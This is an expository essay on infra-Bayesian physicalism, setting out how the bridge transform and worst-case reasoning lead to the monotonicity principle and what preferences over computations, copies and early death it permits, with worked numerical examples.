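# The monotonicity principle and other objections to infra-Bayesian physicalism

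## Background: agents that reason about a universe they belong to

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical theory of agents that belong to the universe they reason about. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it with Alexander Appel in November 2021. An IBP agent gives itself no special place in its picture of the world. Its values depend only on which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. This rests on the view that a thing exists when the universe runs the right computation, anywhere and in any form. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later revision of the theory, calls this view computationalist metaphysics.

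The first version of the theory implies the monotonicity principle. An agent that obeys the principle can never count running an additional computation as a loss, so it cannot prefer that a life of suffering not exist. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy called this the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. The principle follows from how her and Appel's agents represent beliefs and make choices, and was not a starting assumption, so those two things need explaining first.

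### The cartesian model and its bridge rules

Induction is learning about the world from observations. Naturalized induction is induction by a learner that is part of the world it is learning about. Rob Bensinger wrote in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* that this is difficult because the leading models of induction give a reasoner no way to treat its own computations as processes in the world. In a follow-up, *Bridge Collapse* (2014), he called such models Cartesian, after Descartes' division of mind from body. A Cartesian agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only by sending actions through one channel and receiving observations through another.

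Bensinger notes that the standard example is Solomonoff induction, an idealized and uncomputable method of prediction that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. AIXI is the ideal agent that uses this method to choose its actions.

Kosoy complained to Filan that a cartesian agent in this model cannot hold the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis. Quantum field theory describes fields, but the agent needs to predict the pixels of its camera. Each hypothesis must therefore combine the physical laws with bridge rules, which translate between physical quantities and the agent's observations and actions. The laws may be simple, but the bridge rules are extremely complicated, which is awkward for a method justified entirely by Occam's razor.

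Kosoy and Appel don't think it is enough to reply that the translation adds only some extra bits, which a Solomonoff learner gets over quickly. For practical learning algorithms, learning time can grow much faster than the length of the hypothesis. In their example, an agent earns a reward only by entering the right n-digit password, and the time it needs to learn grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ.

The stranger problem concerns which hypotheses count as simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The agent can take a hypothesis that has worked well so far and form a variant in which physics is as usual until all pixels are black, and from then on the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) is different. A physicist would find the variant absurd, because the laws of nature would have to include an enormously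 long physical description of that one camera and that one towel. But for the cartesian agent, "all pixels black" is about the shortest event to describe, so the variant is barely more complex than the original hypothesis and keeps a substantial share of the agent's belief. The agent therefore expects that covering its camera might change physics.

Kosoy and Appel also object that a cartesian agent takes its own existence as given, so it cannot make sense of a theory such as evolution, which people accept partly because it explains how they came to exist. They add that imagined simulators could manipulate the agent by creating a simulation with very simple bridge rules, which would convince the agent that it lives inside one.

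Their alternative starts from a description of the universe that doesn't single out an observer. The agent knows its own source code and searches the described universe for places where that code runs. If the code runs there on a certain input, the agent expects to see that input. This search replaces the bridge rules, so the agent no longer has to learn a separate translation for every physical theory.

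### Choosing by the worst case

An agent inside the universe cannot carry a complete model of it. In a 2021 interview, Kosoy gave Filan two reasons. First, the agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so it is always more complex than any one of them, and none of them can fully describe it. Second, the agent could defy an exact prediction of its own behaviour once it had that prediction. The true world is therefore not among the exact hypotheses the agent could consider, though the usual guarantees of Bayesian learning assume that it is.

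Infra-Bayesianism, an earlier theory by the same two researchers, handles this with an idea from economics and decision theory. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The agent judges each option by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, and picks the option for which that loss is lowest.

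For example, an agent applying the rule must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.3 under one distribution and 0.45 under the other, the endpoints of an interval taken from the 2021 interview. Getting wet is a loss of 10, carrying the umbrella is a loss of 4 in any weather, and staying dry without it is a loss of 0.

| Option | Expected loss if rain has probability 0.3 | Expected loss if rain has probability 0.45 | Worst case |
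|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Carry the umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent carries the umbrella. A Bayesian who averaged the two distributions would assign rain a probability of 0.375, expect a loss of 3.75 from going without the umbrella, and leave it at home. Adding all the probabilities between 0.3 and 0.45 to the set does not change the agent's choice, because expected loss is linear in the probability of rain and so is always worst at one end of the range. The theory can therefore be limited to convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members.

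Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), treats this kind of choice as a game against an adversary, in which the agent picks an option and the adversary then picks a distribution from the set that goes with that option. This pessimism guarantees that the agent's expected loss is at most 4, as long as the true chance of rain lies in the interval.

Kosoy explained to Filan why averaging can fail, using the example of an infinite string of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the odd-numbered ones behave in some way the agent has no hypothesis for. A Bayesian agent has to assume something about the odd bits, such as that they are fair coin flips. If two thirds of them are in fact zeros, the agent can fail to settle on the right rule for the even bits too, even though that rule was among its hypotheses. An agent that uses a set of distributions can specify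 the rule for the even bits without assuming anything about the odd ones.

The theory still uses ordinary probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent usually considers several hypotheses, each of them a set, and has an ordinary prior over them. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses.

### Contributions and ultracontributions

IBP needs a slightly looser object than a set of probability distributions. A contribution on a finite set X is a function θ that gives each element of X a non-negative weight, with a total of at most 1. A probability distribution is a contribution whose total is exactly 1. An ultracontribution is a non-empty set Θ of contributions with three properties:

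- it is closed, so it includes its own boundary;
- it is convex;
- whenever it contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution that is nowhere larger.

The expected loss under Θ is the worst one on offer:

Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x) · L(x)

In the umbrella case, the ultracontribution contains the pairs (0.3 for rain, 0.7 for dry) and (0.45, 0.55), every pair between them, and every pair made by reducing the weights in any of these, such as (0.2, 0.5). The pairs with reduced weights don't affect the choice, because the rule uses the highest expected loss, and removing weight can't raise an expected loss when losses are non-negative.

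The smaller members are useful when the agent reasons about suppositions. To suppose that it rains, the agent keeps only the contributions that put no weight on dry weather. This excludes every full probability distribution in the set, and each remaining contribution has a total weight of at most 0.45, the highest chance of rain that the original belief allowed. The agent handles "suppose this program outputs 0" in the same way, and it compares its own possible policies with a refined version of this step.

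(The third property concerns the amount of weight and nothing else. The monotonicity principle comes from a different closure property, which concerns where the weight lies, and the literature unhelpfully calls both of them "downward closed".)

### One program with two outputs

Suppose a single program outputs 1 if the trillionth digit of π is odd and 0 if it is even. The answer is mathematically determined, but an agent that has not done the calculation does not know it, so as far as the agent can tell, mathematics could be either of two ways. Kosoy and Appel call each of these a computational universe and write Γ for the set of them all. Here Γ is {0, 1}, and y is the correct element.

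With more programs, an element of Γ is a list that gives one output for each program. Two programs with two possible outputs each make four lists, and ten make 1,024. Some programs never halt and so have no output, but the lists assign them one anyway. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because the agent will never see evidence about the invented value.

Φ is the set of ways the physical universe could be. In a simple example, Φ contains three states of a computer screen: showing 0, showing 1, and dark. A different hypothesis may use a different Φ, whose elements are states of tennis balls, atoms, or quantum fields.

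A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief over Γ and Φ, expressed as an ultracontribution on pairs (computational universe, physical state) that includes at least one full probability distribution. In one such hypothesis, the computer runs the program and displays the result. This hypothesis allows only the pairs (0, screen shows 0) and (1, screen shows 1), and does not specify their relative probabilities. In another, the screen stays dark whatever the digit is, so the allowed pairs are (0, dark) and (1, dark). If the digit were different, the physical world would look different under the first hypothesis but the same under the second, at least at the level of detail that Φ offers.

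The theory uses this comparison to define what it means for a universe to run a program, and the comparison only works if the agent is uncertain about the program's output. For example, an agent that is certain 2 + 2 is 4 has no second case to compare with the first.

The last symbol, α, stands for the manifest facts, which are the set of computational universes compatible with what physically happens. If the screen shows 1, the physical facts exclude 0, and α is {1}. If nothing in the universe depends on the digit, the physical facts exclude neither value, and α is {0, 1}.

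A smaller α means more computation, because each program that the universe runs eliminates some elements of α. Many readers find this direction confusing. With two programs of two outputs each, α has four elements if the universe runs neither program, two if it runs exactly one, and one if it runs both. A loss that "increases with α" therefore increases as the universe runs fewer programs.

Physical events might reveal that two programs have the same output without revealing what that output is. Then α is {00, 11}, which doesn't correspond to a list of programs that run, because it relates the two outputs without determining either one. The phrase "which computations run" is therefore shorthand for the more general information in α, but it is accurate enough for most of the argument.

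### Why the loss ignores physical states

A loss function gives each outcome a number that the agent tries to keep low. Defining it on Φ ties the agent's goal to one hypothesis, when the agent has many and may drop any of them. This is a problem even though Φ seems the natural choice, since people usually think they care about physical things. For example, an agent that wants paperclips may find that the best theory of its universe describes quantum fields and includes no paperclips. If its loss applied only to states described in terms of paperclips, the agent would lose its goal when it adopted the better theory.

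Each Φ could come with a dictionary that translates its states into a fixed vocabulary of things that matter. Kosoy and Appel rejected this because the dictionary is another bridge rule and brings back the towel problem. Once "paperclip" is a basic term, the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant doubles when all paperclips are red has a short description.

Γ, by contrast, is the same for every hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel therefore define the loss on pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α, since the physical facts never exclude the correct outputs. Here α specifies which computations run, and y specifies the outputs of all computations. An agent can keep such a loss function even if its theory of physics changes completely.

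The pairs can encode a surprising range of preferences. A selfish agent can want the universe to run its own source code with a nice bath and tasty food as input. An agent can care about someone it never observes, because that person's life is also a computation. A paperclip maximizer has to choose a model of physics in which paperclips make sense, and then want the universe to run that model with many paperclips in it. It therefore values a simulated paperclip exactly as much as a metal one, as Kosoy accepted in the conversation with Filan. Apart from any objection to monotonicity, critics have doubted that computation is an adequate basis for preferences.

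A single program with two outputs has four pairs, so a loss function is a list of four numbers. The universe runs the program in (0, {0}) and (1, {1}), and does not run it in (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}). If the program simulates a person in agony instead of computing a digit of π, most people would want to give higher losses to the pairs in which it runs, and the definitions above allow this. The obstacle appears with the bridge transform, which turns a joint belief over Γ and Φ into a belief about which pair is the actual one.

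## 2021: why the loss must favour more running computations

The bridge transform restricts the loss function indirectly, by limiting what the agent can believe about α. The agent's beliefs always allow for the possibility that the universe runs more programs than the physical evidence shows. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it cannot act on a preference for those extra programs not to run.

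### From a hypothesis to the computations that run

A physicalist hypothesis Θ covers only pairs (y, x) of a computational universe and a physical state. The bridge transform adds α by mapping Θ to Br(Θ), a set of contributions on triples (y, α, x). Since 2025, when a rival version appeared, this one has been called the "liberal bridge transform".

Under Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1, a contribution θ on triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

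1. θ puts weight only on triples in which y belongs to α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, Θ contains the contribution that results from these steps: replace y by s(y) in every triple, delete the weight on triples in which s(y) lies outside α, and drop α from the triples that remain.

Condition 1 repeats that the physical facts never exclude the correct outputs. Condition 2 tests whether every member of α is compatible with what physically happens. If so, swapping the correct computational universe for another member of α, while keeping the physical state the same, must give a situation that the hypothesis already allowed. If the hypothesis excludes the resulting situation, then the physical state depended on the difference between the two universes, and α was too large. A swap to a universe outside α is no evidence either way, so the test deletes that swap's weight.

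When all the weight is on a single triple (y, α, x), the test is easy to do by hand. The triple passes if the hypothesis allows the pair (y′, x) for every y′ in α. Here is the test applied to the digit of π and the two hypotheses about the computer screen.

| Hypothesis | Triple (y, α, x) | Pairs that the hypothesis must allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen displays the output | (0, {0}, shows 0) | (0, shows 0) | passes |
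| Screen displays the output | (0, {0, 1}, shows 0) | (0, shows 0) and (1, shows 0) | fails |
| Screen stays dark | (0, {0, 1}, dark) | (0, dark) and (1, dark) | passes |
| Screen stays dark | (0, {0}, dark) | (0, dark) | passes |

If the screen displays the output, only α = {0} survives, so the universe runs the program. If the screen is dark, nothing about it depends on the digit, yet the transform still allows the answer that the universe runs the program, as well as the answer that it does not. The substitution test can rule out an α that is too large but not one that is too small, because {0} contains nothing else to swap in.

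The same thing happens with every hypothesis. The proofs appendix, *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i*, shows this in proving that Br(Θ) always exists. Any contribution in Θ can be extended by attaching to each y the smallest possible set, {y}. A substitution either leaves y where it is or sends it outside {y}, in which case the test deletes the weight. What remains is never larger than the original contribution, so it is also in Θ. Since α = {y} means that the universe runs every program under consideration, every belief that the bridge transform can produce includes that possibility.

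(The proof also shows that dropping α from Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ. The transform doesn't change what the agent believes about physics or mathematics taken by themselves.)

The transform is useful only if the agent's uncertainty about the digit is Knightian. Suppose a Bayesian gives each output a probability of 0.5 and expects a dark screen either way. Suppose also that some of the weight on output 0 is moved to α = {0, 1}, which means that the program does not run. When every y is replaced by 1, that weight lands on (1, dark), on top of the 0.5 already there. The total then exceeds the 0.5 that the hypothesis allows, so the test fails if any weight is moved. No full probability distribution therefore passes unless the program certainly runs, even though the screen is dark. With sets of distributions, the transform can at least allow for the possibility that a program is not running.

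### How much a physical state can settle

Most physical evidence is less clear than a screen that displays the answer. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 1. The total variation distance between these two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Proposition 2.6 covers this case, assuming the agent is completely uncertain about the output. The highest probability that Br(Θ) allows for the program not running is then 1 minus the total variation distance, which is 0.3 for the lamp.

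The lamp behaves as if it had a 0.7 chance of copying the program (on for 0, off for 1) and a 0.3 chance of ignoring it, in which case it comes on two times out of three. This reproduces both distributions, since the lamp comes on with probability 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 for output 0 and 0.2 for output 1. The 0.3 is the overlap between the two distributions, the part of the lamp's behaviour that doesn't depend on the output.

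The probability can't go higher because of the substitution test. Replacing every y by 1 moves all the weight on triples in which the lamp is on and α is {0, 1} to the pair (1, on), where the hypothesis allows at most 0.2. For the lamp being off, replacing every y by 0 gives a limit of 0.1. The total is therefore at most 0.3, and the proof in *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* constructs a contribution that reaches this limit.

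Nothing keeps the probability above 0, though. The contribution that attaches {y} to each y is still in the belief, and under it the program certainly runs. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy said that the overlap determines the probability that the universe runs the program. That is a fair first approximation, but the proposition only sets a minimum probability of 0.7 and leaves the maximum at 1.

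| Physical set-up | Highest probability that the program does not run | Highest probability that it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Screen stays dark | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp depends partly on the output | 0.3 | 1 |
| Screen displays the output | 0 | 1 |

An agent that prefers the program to run could have a loss of 1 if it doesn't run and 0 if it does. The middle column shows this agent's worst-case expected loss, which it can reduce from 1 to 0.3 by building the lamp, or to 0 by building the display. An agent with the opposite preference has a loss of 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. Its worst-case expected loss, shown in the last column, is 1 whatever it builds, so it has no way to act on its preference.

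### The proof of the principle

To turn the table into a theorem, Kosoy and Appel put the triples in an order. If two triples have the same y and the same x, the one with the smaller α is lower. Moving down therefore means that the universe runs more. The monotonicity principle is the requirement that

L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′) whenever y ∈ α ⊆ α′.

For given mathematical facts, the loss may rise when the universe runs less and may never rise when it runs more.

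Proposition 2.4 states that Br(Θ) is downward closed in this order. If it contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution that results from moving some of the weight to lower triples. This holds because, when α is replaced by a smaller set that still contains y, any swap that lands inside the smaller set would also have landed inside the larger one. The substitution test therefore deletes at least as much weight as before and adds none. The remaining contribution is nowhere larger than one that Θ contains, so Θ contains it too.

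(Kosoy and Appel state the proposition in terms of the stochastic order, in which one contribution is below another if it gives no higher an expected value to any non-negative function that never decreases on the way up. This is the same as moving weight down, and perhaps throwing some away. *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* credits Kosoy with the proof of a companion result, about moving weight up, which treats the weight as a flow through a network.)

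The effect of the closure is easier to see with two programs. Suppose the correct outputs are 00, and the physical state records only the output of program one. The largest possible α is {00, 01}, in which the universe runs program one but not program two. The only other possibility is {00}, in which it runs both. If the physical state records neither output, all eight subsets of Γ that contain 00 are possible. Physical evidence rules out the large sets, but never {00}.

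The remaining step connects this to the loss function. Proposition 3.1 applies to any finite ordered set of points and any downward closed ultracontribution Θ on it. For a function f, define

f_max(p) = the highest value of f at p or at any point below p.

The function f_max is the smallest function that never decreases on the way up and is nowhere less than f. The proposition states that Θ(f) = Θ(f_max), which means that any function f has the same worst case as f_max.

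Kosoy (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, proves this in a few lines. One direction is immediate: f_max is nowhere less than f, so Θ(f) ≤ Θ(f_max). For the other, choose the contribution θ in Θ that gives f_max its highest expected value. For each point p, let k(p) be the point at or below p where f is highest, so that f(k(p)) = f_max(p). Move all the weight at p down to k(p). Because Θ is downward closed, it contains the new contribution, and the expected value of f under that contribution is

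Σ θ(p) · f(k(p)) = Σ θ(p) · f_max(p) = Θ(f_max).

So Θ(f) is at least Θ(f_max), and the two are equal.

Applied to a loss function, the proposition replaces L(y, α) with the highest value of L(y, α′) over all subsets α′ of α that contain y. Suppose a program simulates a person in agony, and the loss is 1 if the universe runs it and 0 if it doesn't. The pair (0, {0, 1}), in which the program does not run, has a loss of 0. But {0} is a subset of {0, 1}, and (0, {0}) has a loss of 1, so the monotone version assigns 1 to both pairs. The same holds for output 1, so all four losses become 1, and an agent with this loss function doesn't care whether the program runs.

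If the loss is 0 when the program runs and 1 when it doesn't, the monotone version is the same as the original, so preferences for running computations don't change.

The theory therefore allows a loss function that penalises running a computation, but the agent's worst-case expected loss is the same as if the penalty applied everywhere. Kosoy and Appel concluded that one might as well require the loss to be monotone from the start, and they named this requirement the monotonicity principle.

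Going from beliefs to choices adds a complication. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the pairs (y, α) in which its own code follows that policy on every history that counts as real. A history counts as real if the universe has run all the agent's earlier decisions along it. Kosoy shows in the same appendix that a larger α leaves fewer such histories. Moving weight to a smaller α can therefore add histories, and the agent's code might not follow the policy on some of them. But running a program that is independent of the agent's own code adds no histories for the agent. For such programs, the argument holds for each policy separately, and this covers the cases that bother people most, such as someone else's suffering.

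### An unwanted program

Suppose an agent has a machine that could run one unwanted program. The loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent considers leaving the machine off. Its hypothesis for that choice has a single physical state, which is the same whatever the program would output.

This hypothesis allows both outputs with that state, so the substitution test excludes nothing. Every contribution on the four pairs (0, {0}), (1, {1}), (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}) is possible, including those that put all their weight on a pair in which the program runs, so the worst-case loss from leaving the machine off is 1. If the agent turns the machine on, the physical state depends on the output, so the program certainly runs and the loss is also 1.

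So far the agent is indifferent. We now add a small benefit, which must also be a computation because the loss depends only on computations. The agent would like to run a second, harmless program, and the loss is 0.01 higher if that program doesn't run. The machine can only run both programs or neither.

| Choice | Loss if nothing runs unseen | Loss if the unwanted program runs unseen | Worst case |
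|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine off | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Turn the machine on | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent turns the machine on. It does so however small the benefit, as long as the benefit is more than zero, and however large the harm. If the unwanted program adds a million to the loss, the worst-case losses are 1,000,000.01 and 1,000,000, and the agent still turns the machine on because the harm appears in both rows and cancels out.

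A Bayesian agent would compare the same options using the probability q that the unwanted program runs somewhere unseen. If the harmless program certainly doesn't run unseen, leaving the machine off has an expected loss of 0.01 + q. The agent turns the machine on only if q is greater than 0.99.

The IBP agent cannot do something similar with its prior, even though it assigns ordinary probabilities to whole hypotheses. It would have to give most of the probability to a hypothesis in which the physical description is complete and nothing else runs, and the 2021 theory has no such hypothesis. A hypothesis concerns outputs and physical states, and α appears only when the agent applies the bridge transform, which always adds the possibility that everything runs. The agent transforms each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states and then averages the results, and the average is still downward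 closed.

The order of those steps affects what the agent can establish. Suppose one hypothesis has the screen show the program's output and another has it show the opposite digit. The program certainly runs under each hypothesis. Mixing the two equally before applying the transform makes the screen equally likely to show either digit, whatever the output, so the evidence that the program runs disappears. Transforming first preserves that evidence. But neither order can give the agent evidence that a program does *not* run.

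If an agent's loss obeys the principle, hidden computations can only help it, so its worst case is always that the universe runs as few computations as the evidence permits. When the screen is dark, the agent plans as if the program isn't running. The possibility of unseen computation distorts an agent's choices only if the agent wants some computation not to happen.

### Why the belief is one-sided

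Kosoy and Appel could have tried to repair the definition so that a dark screen counted as evidence against the program. They kept the one-sided version because of how it behaves when an agent learns more. They say that most of the definition's justification comes from its mathematical properties, and that the intuitive reading of the substitution test was not what originally led them to it. The relevant properties concern refinement, which means replacing a hypothesis with a more informative one or a coarse physical description with a finer one.

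Proposition 2.9 states that if Θ₁ ⊆ Θ₂, so that Θ₁ is the more informative hypothesis, then Br(Θ₁) ⊆ Br(Θ₂). An agent that rules out some possibilities about mathematics and physics should not gain new possibilities about which programs run.

This already creates a problem for a belief that a program isn't running. Suppose an agent with a dark screen goes from complete uncertainty about the digit to a hypothesis in which the output is certainly 1. Every member of α must now be 1, so α can only be {1}, and the program counts as running. If the agent's earlier belief had excluded {1}, becoming better informed would have added a possibility.

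Proposition 2.10 deals with finer physical descriptions. Let t be a map that takes each detailed physical state to the coarse state it belongs to. Then

t(Br(Θ)) ⊆ Br(t(Θ)),

where applying t means forgetting the extra detail. The left side is what an agent believes if it works out which computations run from the detailed description and forgets the detail afterwards. The right side is what it believes if it only ever had the coarse description. The agent with more detail may have a narrower belief, but never one that the coarse description had ruled out.

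Suppose the computer with the dark screen stores the program's output on a memory chip. The coarse description has one state, "dark", while the detailed description has two, "dark with 0 on the chip" and "dark with 1 on the chip". In the detailed description the program certainly runs, because the chip would be different if the output were different. If the agent had concluded from the coarse description that the program does not run, inspecting the chip would have contradicted it. Proposition 2.10 therefore requires the coarse belief to allow for the program running.

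The same argument works without chips or screens, because for any coarse description and any program, one can write a finer description in which some extra detail records the program's output. The coarse belief must be compatible with all of these finer descriptions, so it must allow for every program running. Some form of downward closure therefore follows from the assumptions that a universe which records a program's output counts as running that program and that finer descriptions may only narrow beliefs.

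Some finer descriptions reveal no new computations. If the extra detail is the colour of the computer's case, and the colour is unrelated to the digit once the state of the screen is given, then by Proposition 2.11 the agent's belief about which programs run does not change. But the agent can't know in advance that all further detail will be of this kind.

Refinement can also lower the agent's worst-case loss and can never raise it, because the worst case over a smaller set can't be worse than the worst case over a larger one. The agent therefore has a reason to look for better descriptions of its world.

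Kosoy gave much the same explanation in April 2022, when Filan asked why the theory couldn't allow any loss function. She said an agent can be certain that a program is running, but can at most have Knightian uncertainty about whether it isn't, in which case the agent assumes the worst. This is because the search for finer descriptions of the world never ends. Even beneath quantum fields, there might be "sub-quantum-field thingys" that encode lots of suffering humans. An IBP agent has to take this possibility into account, so it gains nothing by trying to prevent suffering that might be happening anyway.

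The premise that physics might have a deeper layer is hard to dispute, but the theory makes the much stronger assumption that this layer could run any program. It also treats a layer full of suffering humans as no less admissible than an empty one. The agent's preference for simple hypotheses doesn't change this, because it applies only to the descriptions the agent has formulated, not to what might lie beneath them.

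The proof of the principle is not in doubt, so anyone who rejects the principle has to reject one of the proof's assumptions. The obvious candidate is the requirement that better information can only narrow beliefs about which programs run. Kosoy and Appel noted that keeping only the maximal points of the bridge transform, those with the least computation, would avoid the principle, but Propositions 2.9 and 2.10 would no longer hold. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn, although they had not yet proved any learning guarantees for the original version either.

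## 2021: what the principle permits and what it forbids

The monotonicity principle constrains an agent's preference between two situations only when one runs every computation that the other runs and more. The agent may rank all other pairs as it likes, so the principle is less restrictive than the slogan "more computation is better" suggests.

Kosoy's smallest example is a selfish agent with no memory that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Let R be the program "the agent decides what to do after seeing red", and let G be the same program for green. The universe can run neither, only R, only G, or both, and the principle imposes four inequalities:

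- L(neither) ≥ L(only R)
- L(neither) ≥ L(only G)
- L(only R) ≥ L(both)
- L(only G) ≥ L(both)

Running neither program is therefore the worst case and running both is the best, though ties are possible. The principle does not rank running only R against running only G. Suppose that each decision is whether to lift the left or the right hand, so that Γ has four elements. If the universe runs only R, α contains the two elements with the same red decision and different green decisions; if it runs only G, α contains two with the same green decision and different red ones. Neither set contains the other, so the principle does not apply.

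Kosoy gave this example to a reader who thought that the principle fixed a baseline loss, to which the agent then added its own values. She replied that it is just an inequality. Many different loss functions satisfy it:

| Agent | Neither | Only red | Only green | Both | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes red a lot and green a little | 10 | 2 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| Likes red, gets nothing from green | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | yes |
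| Doesn't care about either | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Likes red, dislikes green | 5 | 0 | 8 | 4 | no |

The last agent breaks the principle twice, because it prefers seeing nothing to seeing green, and seeing only red to seeing both. The nearest monotone function, built as in Proposition 3.1, has losses of 8, 4, 8 and 4. This is the same pattern as in the second row, where the agent is indifferent to green instead of disliking it.

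The agent in the second row can still look as if it hates green. If the universe will run exactly one of the two programs, the agent would accept a loss of almost 10 to make it the red one. But if red is certain to run, the agent would accept no loss to prevent green from running as well.

In the interview, Filan applied the principle to a "happy dude living a fun life" and an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist. He took it to require that an agent either want both programs to run or want neither to run. This reading allows slightly too much, since the principle also rules out wanting neither to run. The agent can want both to run, or want the happy life to run and be indifferent to the other, and in either case it can value the happy life far more.

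### The loss of a selfish agent

An agent with a memory has a life made of successive steps. Kosoy and Appel begin with an ordinary cartesian loss L, which gives a number to every complete life d, meaning a sequence of actions and observations that lasts until a fixed time horizon. A physicalist agent also needs numbers for lives that break off early and for universes in which different copies of it have different lives. Definition 3.1 provides them:

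L_phys(y, α) = min over experienced histories h of [ max over complete lives d that begin with h of L(d) ]

A history is experienced if the universe runs the agent's decision at every step along it, which means all members of α agree on what the agent's code does there. The agent considers the worst possible completion of each experienced history, then takes the history with the lowest resulting loss.

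Suppose a life has two steps, and each bad step costs 5 while a good one costs nothing.

| What the agent experiences | Worst complete life that begins this way | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| good, good | good, good | 0 |
| good, bad | good, bad | 5 |
| good, then death | good, bad | 5 |
| bad, good | bad, good | 5 |
| bad, bad | bad, bad | 10 |
| bad, then death | bad, bad | 10 |

In the first row the universe also runs the one-step history "good", whose worst completion has a loss of 5. This doesn't affect the minimum, because the full history has a loss of 0. The same is true whenever the universe runs both a history and its beginning, because the way the history continues can't be worse than the worst possible continuation.

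Dying after a bad first step gives a loss of 10, the same as living through a second bad step, so the agent never strictly prefers death. If it is certain the second step will be bad, it is indifferent between the two. If the second step has even a 1% chance of being good, the expected loss from living is 9.95 and the agent prefers to live.

The principle forces this result. A universe in which the agent has two bad steps runs everything that a universe with an early death runs, and one more decision. The loss from that death must therefore be at least 10. Definition 3.1 uses the lowest figure that the principle permits here, and a loss function that charged 1,000 for the same death could also be monotone. (The formula gives no number if the universe never runs the agent at all, because there is no history to take the minimum over. A monotone loss has to make that case at least as bad as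 any other with the same y.)

Kosoy and Appel say that death must be the worst outcome for a selfish agent. This can be read as saying that death is the worst thing that can happen next at any point in the agent's life, but need not be worse than every life. In the table, dying after a good first step gives a loss of 5, while living through two bad steps gives a loss of 10, so this agent prefers a short good life to a long bad one. The principle permits this preference because neither life contains the other.

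Death here means that the universe never again runs the agent's code on a continuation of its history. The theory requires this continuity to be logical, not physical. Filan asked whether sleep or general anaesthesia would break it. Kosoy replied that they would not, as long as the actions and observations resume from the same point, because the gap adds nothing to the sequence.

The same condition excludes histories that the agent only falsely remembers. Suppose a simulator starts the agent's code with false memories of a good first step and then gives it a good second step. If the universe never ran the first decision, "good, good" is not an experienced history, so it does not lower the loss.

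### Copies and the best-off rule

Now suppose the universe runs two copies of the agent, one with two good steps and the other with two bad ones. Their complete lives have losses of 0 and 10, and Definition 3.1 gives the universe a loss of 0. The best-off copy determines the result and the worse-off copy does not count. ("Copies" here are branches with different histories. Two copies with the same history appear only once in the set of experienced histories, so the theory treats them as one.)

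Kosoy and Appel call the definition "somewhat arbitrary" but say the principle behind it is not. The principle requires that an additional copy never raise the loss, but leaves open how the agent combines the copies. Kosoy later mentioned summing over programs as an alternative and said they had used the minimum because it seemed less extreme.

One such sum, for the two-step life, gives each copy a credit of 10 minus its loss. The loss of the universe is then 20 minus the total credit, where 20 is the total credit if the universe runs all four possible lives. The next table compares this rule with others when a copy with a loss of 5 joins one with a loss of 0.

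| Rule for combining copies | Loss with the first copy alone | Loss after adding the second | Compatible with the principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 20 minus total credit | 10 | 5 | yes |
| Average loss | 0 | 2.5 | no |
| Total loss | 0 | 5 | no |
| Worst-off copy | 0 | 5 | no |

Unlike the best-off rule, the credit rule gives the agent a reason to improve the life of a copy that is not the best-off one, so the principle permits an agent that cares about all of its copies. But a copy with the maximum loss of 10 has a credit of zero, so adding one makes no difference even under this rule. No permitted rule counts adding the most miserable copy as a harm, and the principle forbids averaging the losses, totaling them, or prioritizing the worst-off copy.

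### Where physicalist and cartesian agents agree

If the universe runs exactly one complete life, the physicalist loss is L(d), and the principle doesn't limit its value. The four two-step lives can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, and some loss function expresses each ranking, including the one that puts the life with two bad steps first. An agent can prefer a dull life to an exciting one or care only about its last day. The principle starts to restrict preferences when a life breaks off early or when the universe runs more than one life.

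Corollary 4.3 shows that in causal environments, where the agent's observations depend only on what has already happened to it and what it has already done, every policy has exactly the same worst-case expected loss under the physicalist theory as under the cartesian one.

To compare the two theories, Kosoy and Appel translate the cartesian environment into a physicalist hypothesis. The programs are the agent's decisions after each possible history, so an element of Γ is a complete policy. Each physical state is a complete life of the agent. The agent starts with total uncertainty about which policy its code follows.

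If the agent with two rooms sees red and lifts its left hand, two of its four policies fit what happened, and these two form the largest possible α. Both prescribe lifting the left hand on red, but they prescribe different actions on green, so the universe runs R and need not run G.

The second proofs appendix, by Kosoy, shows that this works for lives of any length. Any history that is not a beginning of the actual life must depart from it somewhere, either at an observation or at an action:

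- If it departs at an observation, it leads to a situation that never arose. Policies that fit the actual life can act differently there, so α does not settle the decision and the universe need not run it.
- If it departs at an action, every policy that fits the actual life does something else at that point, so the history is not an experienced one.

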